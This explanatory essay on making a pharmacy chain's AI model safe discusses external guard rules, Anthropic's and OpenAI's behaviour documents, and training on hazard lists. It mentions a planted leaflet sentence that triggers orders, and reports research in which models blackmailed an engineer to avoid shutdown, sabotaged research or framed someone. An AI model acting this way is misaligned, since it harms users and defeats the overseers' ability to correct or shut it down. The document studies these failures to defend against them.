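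### Guarantees and the meaning of text

The pharmacy chain could use the same approach for several of its hazards, but not for all of them.

| Hazard | Rule outside the model | Can the rule guarantee safety? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant orders without confirmation | The client sends an order only after the customer presses a button | Yes, against unconfirmed orders |
| The assistant orders a medicine that the prescriber has stopped | The client compares the order with the record | Only if the record is up to date |
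| A sentence planted in a leaflet triggers an order | The client never treats leaflet text as a confirmation | Yes, against orders placed this way |
| The customer's record reaches an outside company | The client blocks private data from tools that send it outside | Only if the labels are right |
| The answer omits a warning | The client shows a fixed warning above the answer | Partly |
| The answer reverses an instruction | None | No |
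| A son asks how to crush his mother's sleeping tablets into her food | None | No |

The first four hazards concern which command the client sends or where data go, while the rest depend on what the text means. An answer with the correct dose and one with a dangerous dose both contain information from the leaflet and go to the same customer. Their labels are identical, so a data-flow rule must allow both or block both.

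Even a rule that is always enforced may cover only part of the hazard it came from. The button ensures that somebody confirmed the order, but that person could be a relative holding the customer's phone.

The fixed warning solves only part of the problem. It appears whatever the model writes, but the answer below it might begin "This warning mainly concerns older people", and no rule about data flows would stop that.

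The chain could use a second model to look for such sentences, which may catch many of them, but Doshi and colleagues point out that model-based checks improve reliability without guaranteeing safety. In their example, a checking model might fail to identify an appointment's title as sensitive, or it might block harmless emails.

They also limit their proposal to agents with a specific task, because precise safety requirements are hard to state for general-purpose agents. A company that sells a general assistant can still control the assistant's tools, but it often won't know which data its customers consider private.

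### Written rules inside the model

When a hazard lies in the meaning of text, a company has to rely largely on how the model behaves. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document describing the behaviour they want from their models, and use it to guide training. Both documents combine a few firm prohibitions with a lot of flexible guidance.

*Claude’s Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) covers Anthropic's general-purpose models, but not all of its specialised ones. It has a few "hard constraints", which Claude should never break. According to Fortune (2026), one forbids meaningful help with attacks using biological weapons. Most of the document explains what Claude should weigh when deciding what to do. Anthropic compares this to trusting experienced professionals' judgement instead of giving them a checklist. It also tries to explain the reasons for the hard constraints.

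OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Only OpenAI can set rules at the top level, "root", and neither the companies that build on its models nor their users can override them. Most root rules are prohibitions. Lower levels include defaults, such as avoiding swear words, which a user can override implicitly, for example by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate.

OpenAI keeps revising the document. In October 2025 it added a root-level section discouraging behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally dependent on the assistant, according to its *Model Release Notes*. This addresses the hazard of the lonely customer who stops phoning friends. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified what models should do about false premises and added a section on being clear about their abilities and limits.

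The *Model Spec* separates three kinds of risk: a model may pursue the wrong goal, make a mistake while doing the right task, or follow a harmful instruction. A rule against helping with violence suits the third kind, because the model can recognise the request and refuse. OpenAI's example of the second kind is a wrong dose of medicine. A model whose training strongly favours correct doses can still give a wrong one, and the rule "Do not give wrong doses" contains no information about which doses are wrong. Many entries on the pharmacy's hazard list are mistakes like this, so the chain would do better to supply the right leaflet and check the dose than to rely on a prohibition.

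A model may also fail to follow an adequate rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match the document. Training can lag behind new rules or accidentally teach something else, and it can't cover every situation. A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new setting. OpenAI has released a set of tests meant to cover as many of the document's statements as possible, with a few examples for each. These tests can reveal a misunderstood rule, but they include far too few examples per statement to show that failures are rare.

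The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to create training data. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, criticises the document for giving little context on how Anthropic uses it in training. Anthropic's researchers published some of that detail a few months later.

### Training on the hazard list

The obvious way to turn a hazard list into training is to write examples of each hazard in which the model behaves well. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Teaching Claude Why*. Earlier tests had put models in fictional dilemmas, and some models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios, each giving the AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000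 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option.

This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers used responses that also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. It fell to about 1% when they also used nearly three times as much training text.

The researchers got the same improvement from a very different set of examples with a 28th as much text. In these examples, a user asks the AI for advice on an ethical dilemma, so the AI never has to resist temptation itself. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When the researchers did not have Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

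The difference was larger outside the tests. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice did better on an older version of Anthropic's wider assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had some training on the artificial dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas.

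So a model trained on a hazard list may learn only the listed hazards. If the pharmacy's supplier trains the model on a thousand conversations in which the assistant warns people on warfarin about ibuprofen, the model might pass every test about warfarin and still fail to warn a customer on lithium about ibuprofen, which can raise lithium to dangerous levels. Examples that explain why the assistant checks a customer's other medicines might carry over better to other drugs. That is a guess, because the experiments concerned unethical choices, and a missing warning is usually a mistake rather than a deliberate choice.

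Training on the list also makes the list less useful as a test. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training risky partly because it can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. If the chain trains on all 50 hazards and tests on the same 50, a good score may show only that the model has learned the list.

The supplier could instead train on 25 hazards and test on the other 25. It would have to divide the list by hazard, because a new wording of a familiar hazard is too easy a test. If failures become rarer in both halves, the training has probably taught something general. If they become rarer only for the hazards used in training, other hazards, including those nobody listed, are probably as dangerous as before.

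Direct training is still reasonable for narrow problems. Kutasov and colleagues give the example of a particular trick for getting round a model's safeguards. In a pharmacy, the problem might be a model that keeps confusing two medicines with similar names. Kutasov and colleagues used mostly small and medium-sized models in their experiments, and they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

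### The case for firm rules

These results do not show that firm rules are a bad idea, though they could seem to favour explaining principles over writing prohibitions. The experiments compared training methods, and a company can explain the reasons for a rule without exceptions, as Anthropic tries to do.

Anthropic acknowledges that firm rules can make a model's behaviour more predictable, transparent and testable, but worries that a model may apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. OpenAI relies more on explicit rules, arguing that a model rarely knows a user's full circumstances, so a specific rule can give more consistent results than fresh judgement each time. A published rule also lets outsiders tell whether surprising behaviour is a fault or a choice. If the only instruction were to be helpful and safe, people would have nothing definite to debate, and the model would decide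 where the limits are.

Firm rules also make violations harder to explain away. Suppose the assistant orders insulin without confirmation for a customer who is about to run out. If the rule is "never order without confirmation", the engineer who finds the order in the log knows that something went wrong. If the model is instead supposed to weigh the customer's interests, it can give a plausible reason for the order, and the staff may argue at length about whether there is a fault to fix. This ambiguity would be a serious weakness if the same reasoning later led to a more dangerous order.

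The pharmacy chain should therefore reserve firm rules for acts that are easy to recognise and where a wrong refusal does little harm. For example, a customer who forgets to confirm can usually do so an hour later. "Never discuss crushing tablets" would be a poor rule, because many carers need that information.

Firm rules can also conflict. In the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, a model should default to inaction if two root-level principles conflict. This is sensible when both rules forbid harmful help, but inaction can also be dangerous. For example, a rule against giving medical advice without a pharmacist could conflict with the requirement to tell a customer with signs of a severe allergic reaction to call an ambulance. The chain has to decide in advance that the ambulance message comes first.
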